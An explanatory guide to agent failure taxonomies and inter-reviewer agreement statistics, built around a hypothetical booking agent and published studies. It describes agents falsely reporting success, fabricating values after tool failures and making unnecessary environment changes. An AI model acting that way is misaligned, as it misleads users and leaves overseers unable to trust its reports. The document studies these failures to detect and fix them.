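# Building agent failure taxonomies that different reviewers apply consistently

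## What an agent failure taxonomy is and why reviewers disagree

An agent failure taxonomy is a set of categories for how an AI agent went wrong, with written rules for applying them. An AI agent is a language model that receives a goal and works toward it in a loop. It calls tools such as a search engine or a booking system, reads the results and chooses its next action, often over dozens of steps. The agent's harness is the software that carries out the tool calls and returns the results to the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. A failure can start in the model, the harness or an outside service that neither controls.

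Reviewers work from the trace, the full record of an agent's run, including messages, tool calls, tool results and, where the developers kept them, screenshots. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025), which introduced the MAST taxonomy, used traces averaging more than 15,000 lines. The trace is distinct from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends its run by saying the flight is booked; the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Before assigning any category, reviewers reach a verdict on whether the agent failed at all.

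Failure categories let a team count each kind of failure, compare how systems fail and choose what to fix. A success rate alone doesn't allow this. Cemri and colleagues compared two systems that simulate software companies, MetaGPT and ChatDev. MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer design and coordination failures but about 1.5 times as many verification failures, so the two systems need different improvements. In its guidance for developers, OpenAI aims to reduce thousands of agent events to a few patterns that engineers and managers can both understand, not to build a perfect taxonomy. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) goes further and asks for categories that separate failures needing different measurements or investigations, but it acknowledges that its procedure for building them has little evidence behind it.

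A reviewer is any person or model that assigns categories to failures. Reviewers work from a codebook, a format that comes from qualitative research. *Attempting rigour and replicability in thematic analysis of qualitative research data* (Roberts, Dowell and Nie, 2019) gave each code, or category, a label, a definition, a fuller description, exclusions and examples from the raw data. The exclusions matter as much as the definition, because reviewers use them to rule out categories that seem to fit but don't. A good codebook also has boundary rules for choosing between two categories that both seem to fit. Researchers usually find out where they need these rules by trying a draft on real material. *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care* piloted its codebooks on a subset of responses to check for overlap between neighbouring codes before coding the rest.

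### One trace, four defensible labels

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a seat on a morning flight. The agent calls the airline's booking tool, gets an error, and retries the same call five times with the same result. It then tells the user that the booking succeeded. The airline's database holds no reservation, so the agent clearly failed, but four careful reviewers could still put the trace in four different categories.

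A reviewer who chooses "tool failure" is identifying the first thing that went wrong. The user would have a seat if the tool had worked, and an engineer who reads the label will look for the problem in the booking service. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) classified 1,196 failure episodes from public GitHub discussions and code changes, and found that failures of external tools and interfaces were the largest type, at 26.3%.

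"Repetition" fits too, since the agent made six identical calls and changed nothing between them. Li and colleagues treat repeatedly retrying without using the returned error as a failure of self-regulation. They suggest retry limits, monitoring and recovery logic as remedies.

"Missing verification" describes the agent's failure to look up the reservation before announcing it. A required lookup would have caught the problem whatever caused the error.

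The label "false report" describes the part of the failure that harms the user, who may travel to the airport without a ticket. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) calls it false success when an agent claims to have completed something but the state of the environment shows otherwise. Advani counted 616 false successes among 1,730 failed customer-service runs. They made up 45–47% of failures in airline and retail tasks but 3% in telecom tasks, where a simulated user could check the state independently. An engineer given this label would look at what the agent is allowed to claim and what evidence it needs to do so.

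All four labels are true of the trace, and each leads to a different repair.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Reviewers disagree partly because some label the symptom they can see and others label what they think caused it. Li and colleagues show that the visible symptom does little to identify its cause. A failed tool call may come from a bad argument the agent wrote, an outside service that is down, or a malformed response the agent failed to check. In the largest cluster of their GitHub data, 771 episodes in which agents were carrying out actions, 61% had their source outside the agent and 39% inside it.

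A trace often doesn't show what caused a failure. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of 1,794 traces from coding agents, notes that the logs record every action but don't show where a chain of errors begins or what caused it. One response is to have all reviewers search in the same direction. For *CodeTracer* (2026), reviewers started from the failing test and worked backwards, asking at each step which earlier decision had led to it, until they found no prior error or reached a cause unrelated to the agent's decisions. This helps only partly with the booking agent, because a lookup that never happened is not a step in the trace, and a reviewer working back through the recorded steps can easily miss it.

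The booking trace also contains several failures, and a rule of one label per trace forces reviewers to rank them. Some will pick the earliest failure and others the most harmful. Multiple failures are common. Li and colleagues found more than one in 301 of the 467 GitHub issues and code changes that contained qualifying failures, so they labelled single failure episodes instead of whole documents. Even a successful run can contain errors. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering run that reached the correct answer after eight wasted search cycles and a check that contradicted the agent's own reasoning. A reviewer labelling the whole trace would record a success, while one labelling steps would record several errors.

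Missing evidence can change the label. The verdict on the booking agent rested on the airline's database, which lies outside the trace. If reviewers had no access to the database and the error were a timeout, the first request may have gone through before the connection dropped. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) addresses this situation, in which blind retries after an ambiguous error can duplicate the action. The user might then have no seat, one seat or six. If there are six, the closing message was technically true and the serious failure is the repetition.

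Reviewers handle such gaps differently. For *CUA-SWE* (2026), two reviewers labelled the same 32 traces of agents that repair software through its visual interface. They always agreed on whether the agent had observed the relevant behaviour on screen, but less often on whether it had interpreted and diagnosed the problem. Many of their disagreements were between "not observed" and "unknown". *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) similarly found that, for agents doing research tasks, failures that leave a concrete artefact, such as code that contradicts the written report, were easier to settle than failures that required judging the agent's thinking.

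Reviewers also disagree because of how the categories are worded. The taxonomy in *APEX-Accounting* (2026) includes misunderstanding a tool's output or error, repeating the same steps in a loop, not verifying the final output, and not retrying or using an available fallback. The first three fit the booking agent. The fourth is arguable because the agent did retry, uselessly, and the definition leaves reviewers to decide whether that counts. MAST defines step repetition as needlessly redoing completed steps, and a reviewer who reads this literally could object that the booking was never completed.

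Overlap of this kind lowers agreement between reviewers. In their pilot round, Li and colleagues reached a kappa of only about 0.3 to 0.4, which they blamed on ambiguous boundary cases and inconsistent readings of the finer categories. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. After they revised the codebook and its boundary rules, two people labelling independently reached 0.61 to 0.79, depending on the question and the material. A single question can resolve some overlaps. *AgentRx* (2026) separates an agent that formed the wrong plan from one that departed from a good plan by asking whether the plan was correct.

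Better wording helps less when reviewers disagree because they know different things. In a test for *Trajectories That Segment Themselves* (2026), a reader without engineering knowledge of the code divided 13 agent traces into stretches of work. The reader placed 62 boundaries and matched 24 of the 40 that the agents had declared, about twice as many as random placement would match, but often could not tell a move to another file from a move to another explanation. Similarly, an engineer who knows the airline's booking tool can understand an error message from it better than a customer-service manager can.

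Experts disagree too, because they have different views of what the agent should have done. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three specialists, each with at least five years' experience in AI, marked the steps they thought caused failure in 289 traces. Of the steps that anyone marked, 16.2% were marked by all three specialists and 56.1% by only one. In one of the paper's examples, an analyst faults a step because they expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept the same step because they are content for the agents to start from code. The researchers deliberately gave no guidance on such matters, so the figures measure how much experts disagree before they share any rules. A codebook with boundary rules might bring them much closer.

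People classifying software defects and hospital incidents faced these problems long before language-model agents existed. Orthogonal Defect Classification (1992) codes each software defect on separate attributes, such as the kind of correction it needed and the activity that exposed it. Hospital schemes code events that harmed a patient or could have done so, typically by incident type and contributing circumstances. Agents add another difficulty because, as Li and colleagues observe, responsibility is spread across models, prompts, memory, tools and human feedback.

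### Reliability, validity and usefulness

A team wants its labels to be reliable, valid and useful. Reliability means that reviewers give the same failure the same label. Roberts and colleagues describe it as consistency of judgement, both between reviewers and in one reviewer over time. Validity means that the failure fits the definition of the category it was given. Usefulness means that the label changes what somebody does next, and for the better. Labels often have all three properties, but the booking agent shows how they can have some without the others.

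Reviewers can agree perfectly on a wrong label. Suppose the booking service was working normally and rejected the call because the agent had written the date in the wrong format, which can only be discovered by reading the tool's documentation. Suppose the codebook also reserves "tool failure" for faults outside the agent. Three reviewers who have not read the documentation see six errors and all choose "tool failure", even though the fault was the agent's.

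Language models used as reviewers can produce the same result on a large scale. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that they tend to agree with one another more than people do and have their own biases. Advani identified one such bias by asking five models to tell false successes from real ones. Even when given the full task specification, none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because confident closing language swayed them. Several models could well agree, based only on the booking agent's last sentence, that it succeeded.

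Validity can also exist without reliability. If one of the three reviewers opens the documentation and chooses "wrong argument", the label is correct but agreement falls. A team that looked only at the agreement score would see this as a setback, and a majority vote would discard the correct label.

A label can be reliable and valid but still be of little use. Reviewers can all correctly agree that the booking agent repeated itself, but if the team responds by capping retries at one, the user may just get the false confirmation sooner. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that, in tests with persistent tool faults, fabricated answers were concentrated in runs where the agent retried a visibly failing call at most once, and reached 20.7% of those runs. This suggests that reducing repetition may not reduce false reports.

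A label can be useful even when it is wrong and other reviewers disagree with it, though this is largely a matter of luck. For example, one reviewer might wrongly blame the booking service while the others disagree. An engineer who inspects the service might then notice that it returns errors as ordinary text, in a response whose status field reads "success". Correcting that field may do more good than the right label would have. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that after a tool failed, agents asserted values they did not have, or invented reasons for withholding them, in 10–25% of cases, and that the rate depended almost entirely on whether the response signalled the failure. Adding a sentence naming a failure state to the prompt cut the rate by an order of magnitude.

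Teams can't count on mistakes like that, and a wrong label can also do harm. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for improving customer-service agents from their own failures, says that a confirmed failure is not by itself evidence that the model should change. Where feasible, the system replays the case while varying the model, its instructions and the tool separately, and it labels the failure "multi-cause or unknown" if the replays don't isolate a cause. This is meant to avoid training a model to work around a broken tool.

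## Measuring agreement between reviewers

A team that revises its codebook needs to know whether its reviewers agree more than before. On the same labels, one common measure of agreement can be above 0.9 while another is below 0.3. The gap is widest for rare failures, which are often the ones a team most wants to catch.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of cases that reviewers labeled the same way. *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (González-Prieto, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two researchers who decided whether each of 15 published studies belonged in a literature review. Both said yes to 4 studies and no to 6. On the other 5, the second researcher said yes and the first said no. They agreed on 10 of 15, so raw agreement is 67%. The calculation is the same when two reviewers decide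 whether each of 15 traces contains a false report.

Two people labelling at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, estimates how often from each person's overall use of the labels. The first researcher said yes to 4 of the 15 studies and the second to 9. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes with probability 4/15 × 9/15 = 0.160, and both would say no with probability 11/15 × 6/15 = 0.293. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.453. With Po for the observed agreement and Pe for the agreement expected by chance:

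kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) = (0.667 − 0.453) / (1 − 0.453) = 0.39

The top of the fraction is the agreement beyond chance, and the bottom is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. The researchers therefore achieved 39% of that maximum. A negative kappa means reviewers agreed less often than chance would predict. *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* shows algebraically that raw agreement is always higher than kappa unless agreement is perfect.

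Kappa's correction for chance rests on a doubtful assumption about how people label. McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, points out that Pe estimates chance agreement correctly only if reviewers guessed on every item, independently, and at rates close to their overall use of each label. A reviewer who reads a trace closely but misunderstands the codebook isn't guessing. It is therefore safer to treat kappa as a comparison with a fixed baseline than as a measure of agreement with lucky guesses removed.

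### More than two reviewers and missing labels

Cohen's kappa compares exactly two reviewers. Fleiss' kappa extends it to larger groups by measuring how often pairs of reviewers agree. Suppose three reviewers sort ten traces into "tool failure" and "repetition". They are unanimous on six traces and split two to one on four. All three pairs of reviewers agree on a unanimous trace, but only one pair in three agrees on a split one, so observed agreement is Po = (6 × 1 + 4 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.73. To estimate chance agreement, Pe, Fleiss' method pools all the labels and sums the squares of the categories' shares. If each category received 15 of the 30 labels, Pe = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 and kappa is 0.47.

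*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives the general formula for Po. If r reviewers label each trace and r(k) of them choose category k, agreement on that trace is the sum of r(k) × (r(k) − 1) over all categories, divided by r × (r − 1). Po is the average of this value over all traces. Different reviewers can label different traces, but every trace needs the same number of labels.

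Pooling the labels also changes the result when there are only two reviewers. In the literature review, 13 of the 30 labels were yes and 17 were no. Pooling them raises chance agreement from 0.45 to 0.51 and lowers the coefficient from 0.39 to 0.32. This two-reviewer version is called Scott's pi. It is lower here because one researcher said yes more than twice as often as the other. Cohen's formula includes that difference in its estimate of chance agreement, which lowers the estimate. The pooled formula treats the difference as disagreement, so it suits a codebook that any reviewer should be able to apply in the same way.

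Real labelling projects have gaps, because people fall ill, skip traces or join late. Krippendorff's alpha allows for this and works with any number of reviewers. It compares the disagreements that occurred with the number expected by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The two researchers disagreed on 5 studies. Pairing their 30 labels at random would produce an average of 13 × 17 / 29 = 7.62 disagreements, so alpha is 1 − 5/7.62 = 0.34. The divisor is 29, not 30, because a label can't be paired with itself. This correction makes little difference in large samples.

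Alpha excludes traces that only one reviewer labelled. If a team has labelled 300 traces but only 40 have a second label, its alpha describes only those 40. Alpha can also count some disagreements as worse than others, provided the team can specify how far apart two labels are. González-Prieto and colleagues prefer alpha to the older coefficients, but they advise against dividing the material among separate teams and calculating a single figure, even though alpha permits it. The teams may interpret the codebook differently and receive contradictory advice.

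### Rare categories

Suppose two reviewers check 100 traces for false reports. Both say yes to 2 traces and no to 90, and each says yes to 4 that the other rejects. Raw agreement is 92%. Each reviewer says yes to 6 traces in total, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.887, and kappa is only 0.29.

Now suppose false reports are common. Both reviewers say yes to 46 traces and no to another 46, and again each says yes to 4 that the other rejects. Raw agreement is still 92%, but chance agreement is now 50% and kappa is 0.84.

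Gwet proposed another coefficient, AC1, for cases like the 100 traces with few false reports. It assumes that a reviewer either knows the right label or guesses, and that agreement is due to chance only when at least one reviewer guessed. With two categories, a guess matches the other reviewer's label half the time. Gwet estimates the amount of guessing from how evenly the labels are spread, reasoning that guessing is unlikely to produce a lopsided spread. If q is the average share of yes labels, chance agreement is 2q(1 − q). For the false reports this is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.113, and AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113) = 0.91. With more than two categories, chance agreement is the sum of q(1 − q) over the categories, divided by one less than the number of categories, as *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* sets out.

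A simpler measure is agreement on the positive cases, which is twice the number of traces both reviewers marked yes, divided by the total number of yes labels. For the rare false reports, it is 4/12, or 0.33. Lewis and Sauro, in *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research*, describe a similar measure that counts traces instead of labels. It divides the number of traces both reviewers marked yes by the number at least one marked yes, which here gives 2/10, or 0.20. Usability researchers use it when evaluators list the problems they find, because nobody can count the problems both evaluators correctly left out.

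The table adds a third situation, in which one reviewer finds six false reports and the other says no to every trace without reading any.

| 100 traces | Rare: 2 joint yes, 8 split, 90 joint no | Common: 46 joint yes, 8 split, 46 joint no | One reviewer never says yes: 6 split, 94 joint no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% | 94% |
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
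| Agreement on positive cases | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.00 |

For a rare category, raw agreement and AC1 mostly measure how many traces lack the failure, so both rise if a reviewer stops reading and marks every trace "no". They can hide an almost complete failure to agree on which traces have it. A kappa of 0.29 doesn't show on its own that the reviewers agreed on 92 traces, or whether it is low because they disagreed often or because the category is rare. Agreement on the positive cases rests on only ten traces here, because it leaves out the 90 that both reviewers marked "no". Those 90 matter if the team is worried about false alarms. Readers can calculate all of these figures from the four counts, so a team should publish the counts too.

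Statisticians call it a paradox when raw agreement is high but kappa is low. Gwet gives the example of two raters who classified 125 people and agreed on 94% of them, yet scored −0.03 on the pooled coefficient, and argues that such raters should count as reliable. But these raters never agreed that any particular person belonged to the rarer category, so whether −0.03 is misleading depends on whether anyone needs to find the people in that category.

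If two reviewers are each right 95% of the time, whether or not a failure is present, and make their errors independently, Gwet's formulas give a raw agreement of 90.5% however common the failure is. Kappa is 0.81 when half the traces contain the failure, 0.45 when one in 20 does and 0.14 when one in 100 does. The lower kappa is fair even though the reviewers' skill hasn't changed, because their yes labels are less trustworthy when the failure is rare. Half of each reviewer's yes labels are wrong at one in 20, and about 84% are wrong at one in 100. AC1 rises from 0.81 to 0.89 as the share of traces containing the failure falls from half to one in 100.

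*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013) favours AC1 because it stays close to raw agreement. The paper, which Gwet co-wrote, compares the two measures on interviews in which pairs of clinicians diagnosed personality disorders. One pair saw 19 patients and jointly diagnosed one case each of histrionic and antisocial disorder. They disagreed about one patient for histrionic disorder and two for antisocial disorder. The extra disagreement lowered kappa from 0.64 to 0.44 but AC1 only from 0.94 to 0.87. Kappa is unstable with so few cases. But another pair, who saw eight patients, scored 0.86 on AC1 for avoidant disorder without ever jointly diagnosing it, so AC1, much like raw agreement, can be high even when reviewers never agree that a category applies.

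AC1's model also fits agent failures poorly. It assumes that a reviewer who isn't guessing is right, so two reviewers who aren't guessing could never disagree. The specialists in In and colleagues' study often disagreed because they had different views of what the agent should have done, not because they were guessing. AC1 can usefully supplement kappa for a rare category, but it shouldn't replace agreement on the positive cases.

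### Near-zero kappas in SWE-Misbehavior

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) ran into the problem while testing language models as reviewers. The benchmark covers 11 kinds of misbehaviour in coding agents, and a language model judges four of them: reading too few or too many files, failing to carry out the instructions, making unnecessary changes to the computing environment (such as installing packages) and wasting resources (such as repeating a failing command). Three people marked 200 traces yes or no for each of these four kinds. The researchers then compared the majority answer with the answers of three models.

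| Raw agreement / kappa | Files read | Instructions | Environment | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.5% / 0.85 | 72.0% / 0.37 | 92.5% / −0.01 | 93.5% / −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0% / 0.08 | 68.5% / −0.12 | 98.0% / −0.01 | 98.0% / −0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.0% / −0.01 | 70.5% / −0.03 | 74.0% / −0.01 | 48.0% / 0.01 |

Do and colleagues attribute the kappas below zero largely to the rarity of environment and resource violations in most of their tasks. When nearly every label is "no violation", chance agreement is close to 1, and a few disagreements can bring kappa down to zero or below. They also read the models' reasoning and found that disagreements were concentrated in runs with very long logs, where they suspect the models failed to track cumulative resource use.

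Environment violations are rare, which explains how Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the human majority could agree on 98% of the 200 traces with a kappa of −0.01. The result still isn't reassuring. They disagreed on four traces, and the slightly negative kappa means that each flagged at least one trace but they never flagged the same one. If they had flagged even one violation in common, kappa would have been about 0.32. The same reasoning applies to Gemini 3 Flash on environment and resource violations.

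Rarity does not explain some other cells in the table. DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with people about wasted resources on only 48% of traces, so its raw agreement was low as well. For files read, all three models were compared with the same human labels, so prevalence was the same for each. Gemini 3 Flash still scored 0.85 while the other two scored near zero, which suggests a real difference between the models.

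The researchers chose Gemini 3 Flash as their main judge because it had the best overall agreement, but its average kappa of 0.30 doesn't represent its agreement on any of the four questions. The model appears to be good at judging which files an agent read, but these traces don't show that its environment and resource flags match human ones. One of the paper's most striking results, environment violations in 53% of runs for one combination of agent and task, depends on those flags. Since violations were evidently more common in that setting, a second human check on traces from it would test the judge much better than a random sample does.

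### Several labels on one trace

Agreement is harder to define when a trace can have more than one label. Suppose a codebook has ten categories and reviewers may choose as many as apply. One reviewer labels the booking agent's trace with tool failure, repetition and false report, while another labels it with repetition, missing verification and false report. Under exact-set matching, which counts only identical sets as agreement, the reviewers disagree. If the team treats each category as a separate yes-or-no question, they agree on eight of the ten.

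Exact-set matching gives no credit for the two labels the reviewers share, and it becomes harsher as reviewers use more labels. Pooling the yes-or-no answers overstates agreement, because most categories don't apply to most traces. If the team added ten categories that nobody used, agreement on the booking trace would rise from 80% to 90%. Calculating kappa separately for each category's yes-or-no answers avoids both problems.

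González-Prieto and colleagues describe a more structured option, in which reviewers can apply several groups of codes to one passage but must choose a single code within each group. One version of alpha measures whether reviewers agreed that a group applied, and another measures whether they chose the same code within it. Comparing the two can show, for example, that reviewers reliably notice a tool problem but can't agree on what kind it was.

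A single overall figure, such as the kappa of 0.88 reported for MAST, can't show which categories reviewers apply consistently. Calculating kappa for each category can, but the result may be very low or undefined even when reviewers almost always agree. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to extracts from medical records, with 20 observations per item. On one item, they agreed 97% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.027. On five others, they all gave the same answer every time, so kappa couldn't be calculated because chance agreement was 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. A team should report such a category as having no variation, since the result doesn't show whether reviewers would recognise the failure if it occurred. The study also traced much of the weaker agreement to a single rater, which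 is a reason to compare reviewers as well as categories.

When reviewers must choose one label from several, a team can find the boundary they disagree on by merging categories and recalculating agreement. *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) develops this approach using two neurologists who sorted 149 patients into four classes of multiple sclerosis diagnosis: "certain", "probable", "possible", and "doubtful or no". They chose the same class for 43% of patients, which gives a kappa of 0.21. Merging "certain" with "probable" raises kappa to 0.33, and also merging "possible" with "doubtful or no" raises it to 0.41. In the largest group of disagreements, one neurologist called 33 patients "probable" and the other called them "certain", so the two evidently used different standards for certainty.

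An agent team can likewise merge "tool failure" and "repetition" and recompute kappa. If kappa rises sharply, the codebook probably needs a rule for telling the two apart. The rise alone doesn't justify keeping them merged, because the combined category may be too broad to guide a repair.

### How many traces a team needs

An agreement score from a small sample is only a rough estimate. McHugh gives a formula for the standard error of kappa:

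standard error = √[Po(1 − Po) / (n(1 − Pe)²)]

In the literature review, n is 15, Po is 0.667 and Pe is 0.453, which gives a standard error of 0.22. The 95% confidence interval is 0.39 ± 1.96 × 0.22, or −0.05 to 0.83. The researchers might have agreed no better than chance, or very well. With 150 studies in the same proportions, the standard error would be 0.07 and the interval would run from 0.25 to 0.53, about a third as wide.

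McHugh's formula for kappa's confidence interval works badly for rare categories. In an example from Lewis and Sauro, two researchers judged whether each of 52 user comments was about a website's appearance. Both said yes to 3 comments and no to 47, and they disagreed on 2. Kappa is 0.73, but the formula gives an interval of 0.36 to 1.10, even though kappa can't exceed 1.

Resampling, also called bootstrapping, avoids this. The team draws traces at random from its labelled set, each with all its reviewers' labels, and puts each one back before the next draw, until it has drawn as many as the set contains. It calculates kappa for the new set, repeats the process thousands of times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the kappas. This interval is 0.09 to 0.74 for the 15 studies, and roughly 0.28 to 0.50 for 150 studies in the same proportions. If the team labels failure episodes,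 it should still draw whole traces, because episodes from the same trace tend to be similar.

Resampling also shows how little information a rare category contains. In the 100 traces with few false reports, both reviewers answered yes on only two. About 13% of resamples will contain neither of those two (0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times), and in those resamples kappa is zero or below. The 95% interval therefore includes zero, even though the reviewers agreed on 92% of the traces. The method fails when reviewers agree on every trace. If they agree on 15 out of 15, for example, every resample also shows perfect agreement and the interval shrinks to a single point, although 15 agreements don't prove perfect reliability.

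McHugh recommends at least 30 comparisons as a rule of thumb. If a reviewer finds a failure in 6% of traces, they would need to label about 500 traces to get 30 yes labels. The team can reduce this number by using a keyword search or an automatic check to add traces that probably contain the failure. It should report agreement on these traces separately, because kappa depends on how common the failure is in the sample. A team that knows what level of agreement it needs can also plan the sample size in advance. The scintigraphy study used published tables to determine that it needed 59 cases to test against a kappa of 0.50 with 90% power.

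These intervals describe how the same reviewers would do on other traces. Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, notes that the usual methods ignore the additional uncertainty from the choice of reviewers. Even if two colleagues who wrote the codebook together agree closely on 1,000 traces, a new colleague may apply it differently. *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* shows that a widely used variance formula, included in the statistics program SPSS, is not valid for confidence intervals around Fleiss' kappa.

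### What level is high enough

Landis and Koch set the best-known thresholds for kappa. They called values of 0.21–0.40 fair, 0.41–0.60 moderate, 0.61–0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. They chose these bands to discuss the multiple sclerosis example and described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary".

McHugh, who attributes the bands to Cohen, considers them too lenient for health care, where bad data can change how patients are treated. McHugh instead rates agreement below 0.60 as inadequate, 0.60–0.79 as moderate, 0.80–0.90 as strong and above 0.90 as almost perfect. The concern about patients is reasonable, but part of the statistical argument is weak. McHugh squares kappa to estimate how much of the data is reliable, as one would with an ordinary correlation. Landis and Koch compare kappa to an intraclass correlation, which is already a share of variance and does not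 need to be squared.

Krippendorff's rule of thumb comes from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and other media. According to González-Prieto and colleagues, it sets an alpha of 0.667 as the minimum for drawing conclusions and treats 0.80 as evidence of reliability. After revising their codebook, Li and colleagues reached kappas of 0.61 to 0.79, which are substantial on Landis and Koch's scale and moderate on McHugh's. These kappas fall on both sides of Krippendorff's minimum. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying any of these scales to AC1. On Landis and Koch's scale, the AC1 of 0.91 for rare false reports would be "almost perfect", although the two reviewers agreed on only two of the ten traces that either had flagged.

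No general threshold can determine whether labels are good enough for a particular purpose. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* says the level of agreement required depends on how people will use the assessment. McHugh describes a comparison of human and automated detection of abnormalities in biological samples, with raw agreement of 94.2% and a kappa of 0.555. A laboratory director can't tell from either number whether patients are getting correct results, because that depends on which abnormalities were missed and what happens to a patient when one is missed.

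The labels for the rare false reports are reliable enough for some uses but not others. Each reviewer counted six false reports in 100 traces, so a manager who only wants to know whether the rate is closer to 5% or 50% would get the same answer from either reviewer, despite a kappa of 0.29. An engineer asked to repair the six traces would get a largely different list depending on who did the labelling. If one confirmed false report is enough to stop a release, either reviewer's list is too unreliable, and a second person should check every trace that either reviewer flagged.

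A team can decide how much agreement it needs by working out the consequences of a wrong label. A team choosing between two repairs can tolerate a good deal of disagreement if one category is five times as common as the other and reviewers don't consistently confuse the two. It needs much better labels to tell whether a repair has reduced a failure from 6% of runs to 4%, because a slight change in how reviewers apply the category could produce the same difference.

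## Choosing what to label: the verdict, the unit and the point of failure

Reviewers can agree on a category only if they are labelling the same thing. They must first settle whether the agent failed, whether a label applies to the whole trace or part of it, and which step counts as the point of failure.

### Whether the agent failed

Benchmarks often take the verdict from a script that compares the agent's answer with a reference or inspects a database when the run ends. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked such verdicts for agents that operate websites and desktop software through the screen. They examined 150 public traces that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%).

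The reviewers first chose one of four verdicts: a genuine agent failure, a false negative (the agent did the task but the checker rejected it), a broken task that the agent had no way to complete, or "unclear". They then assigned a failure category to the genuine failures only. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, independently labelled all 150 traces using the same codebook. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the traces without seeing the models' answers or each other's. For those 104, the final label was the one the two groups agreed on, or the result of a majority vote if they differed. The other 46 kept the label that both models had agreed on.

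| Benchmark | Traces | Genuine failure | False negative | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

The checkers failed in different ways. WebArena's marked an agent wrong for a correct list of five book recommendations. AssistantBench sends agents to the live web, where some ran into broken search engines or CAPTCHAs. One OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. WorkArena, which checks specific database records, had no wrong verdicts in a sample of 24, but its true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 14%.

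Without the first stage, 23 traces with wrong verdicts would have received agent failure categories. The audit can't show how often benchmarks score failed runs as successes, because it included no traces scored as successes. A checker that read only the booking agent's closing message would make that mistake.

The four verdicts can also miss false reports when the task is broken. If the airline's booking service is down throughout the run, the task is broken and the trace never reaches the second stage, even though the agent told the user that the seat was booked. A team that cares about false reports should look for them in broken tasks too.

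### Why reviewers agreed more on verdicts than on categories

The two models gave the same verdict on 92.7% of traces, for a kappa of 0.71, but their kappa for categories was only 0.41. They disagreed on 74 of the 150 traces. In 11 of those they gave different verdicts, and in the other 63 both attributed the failure to the agent but chose different categories.

Dong and colleagues adapted their categories from MAST, removing those that apply only to teams of agents.

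| Group | Categories, with number of genuine failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and specification | Planning loop 20, violated instruction 18, reliance on a nonexistent feature 5 | 35.2% |
| Execution and grounding | Wrong control or screen position 9, bad tool arguments 6, lost information 2 | 13.9% |
| Verification and feedback | Repeating an action that has no effect 36, stopping early 8, missed or incorrect check 4 | 39.3% |
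| Other | 6 | 4.9% |
| Ambiguous between groups | 8 | 6.6% |

The two largest categories both involve repetition and together cover 56 of the 122 failures. Under the codebook's boundary rule, repetition is a planning loop if the agent can't develop an alternative, and a feedback failure if the agent has a workable plan but doesn't notice that its action changed nothing. For example, one agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Reviewers have to judge what the agent could have planned and what it noticed. A trace may not show either, which may explain part of the low kappa.

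The human figures look worse than the models' partly because people reviewed a deliberately hard subset of 104 traces, made up of all 74 on which the models disagreed and only 30 of the 76 on which they agreed completely. The two human groups reached a kappa of 0.59 on verdicts, with 85.6% raw agreement. That kappa isn't comparable with the models' 0.71, which comes from all 150 traces. On the 104 traces that people reviewed, the models gave the same verdict 89% of the time, only slightly more often than the human groups did. Kappa between a human group and a model ranged from 0.19 to 0.32, and Fleiss' kappa for all four was 0.36. Choosing traces on which the models gave different verdicts lowers human–model agreement, because a person can match at most one of the models.

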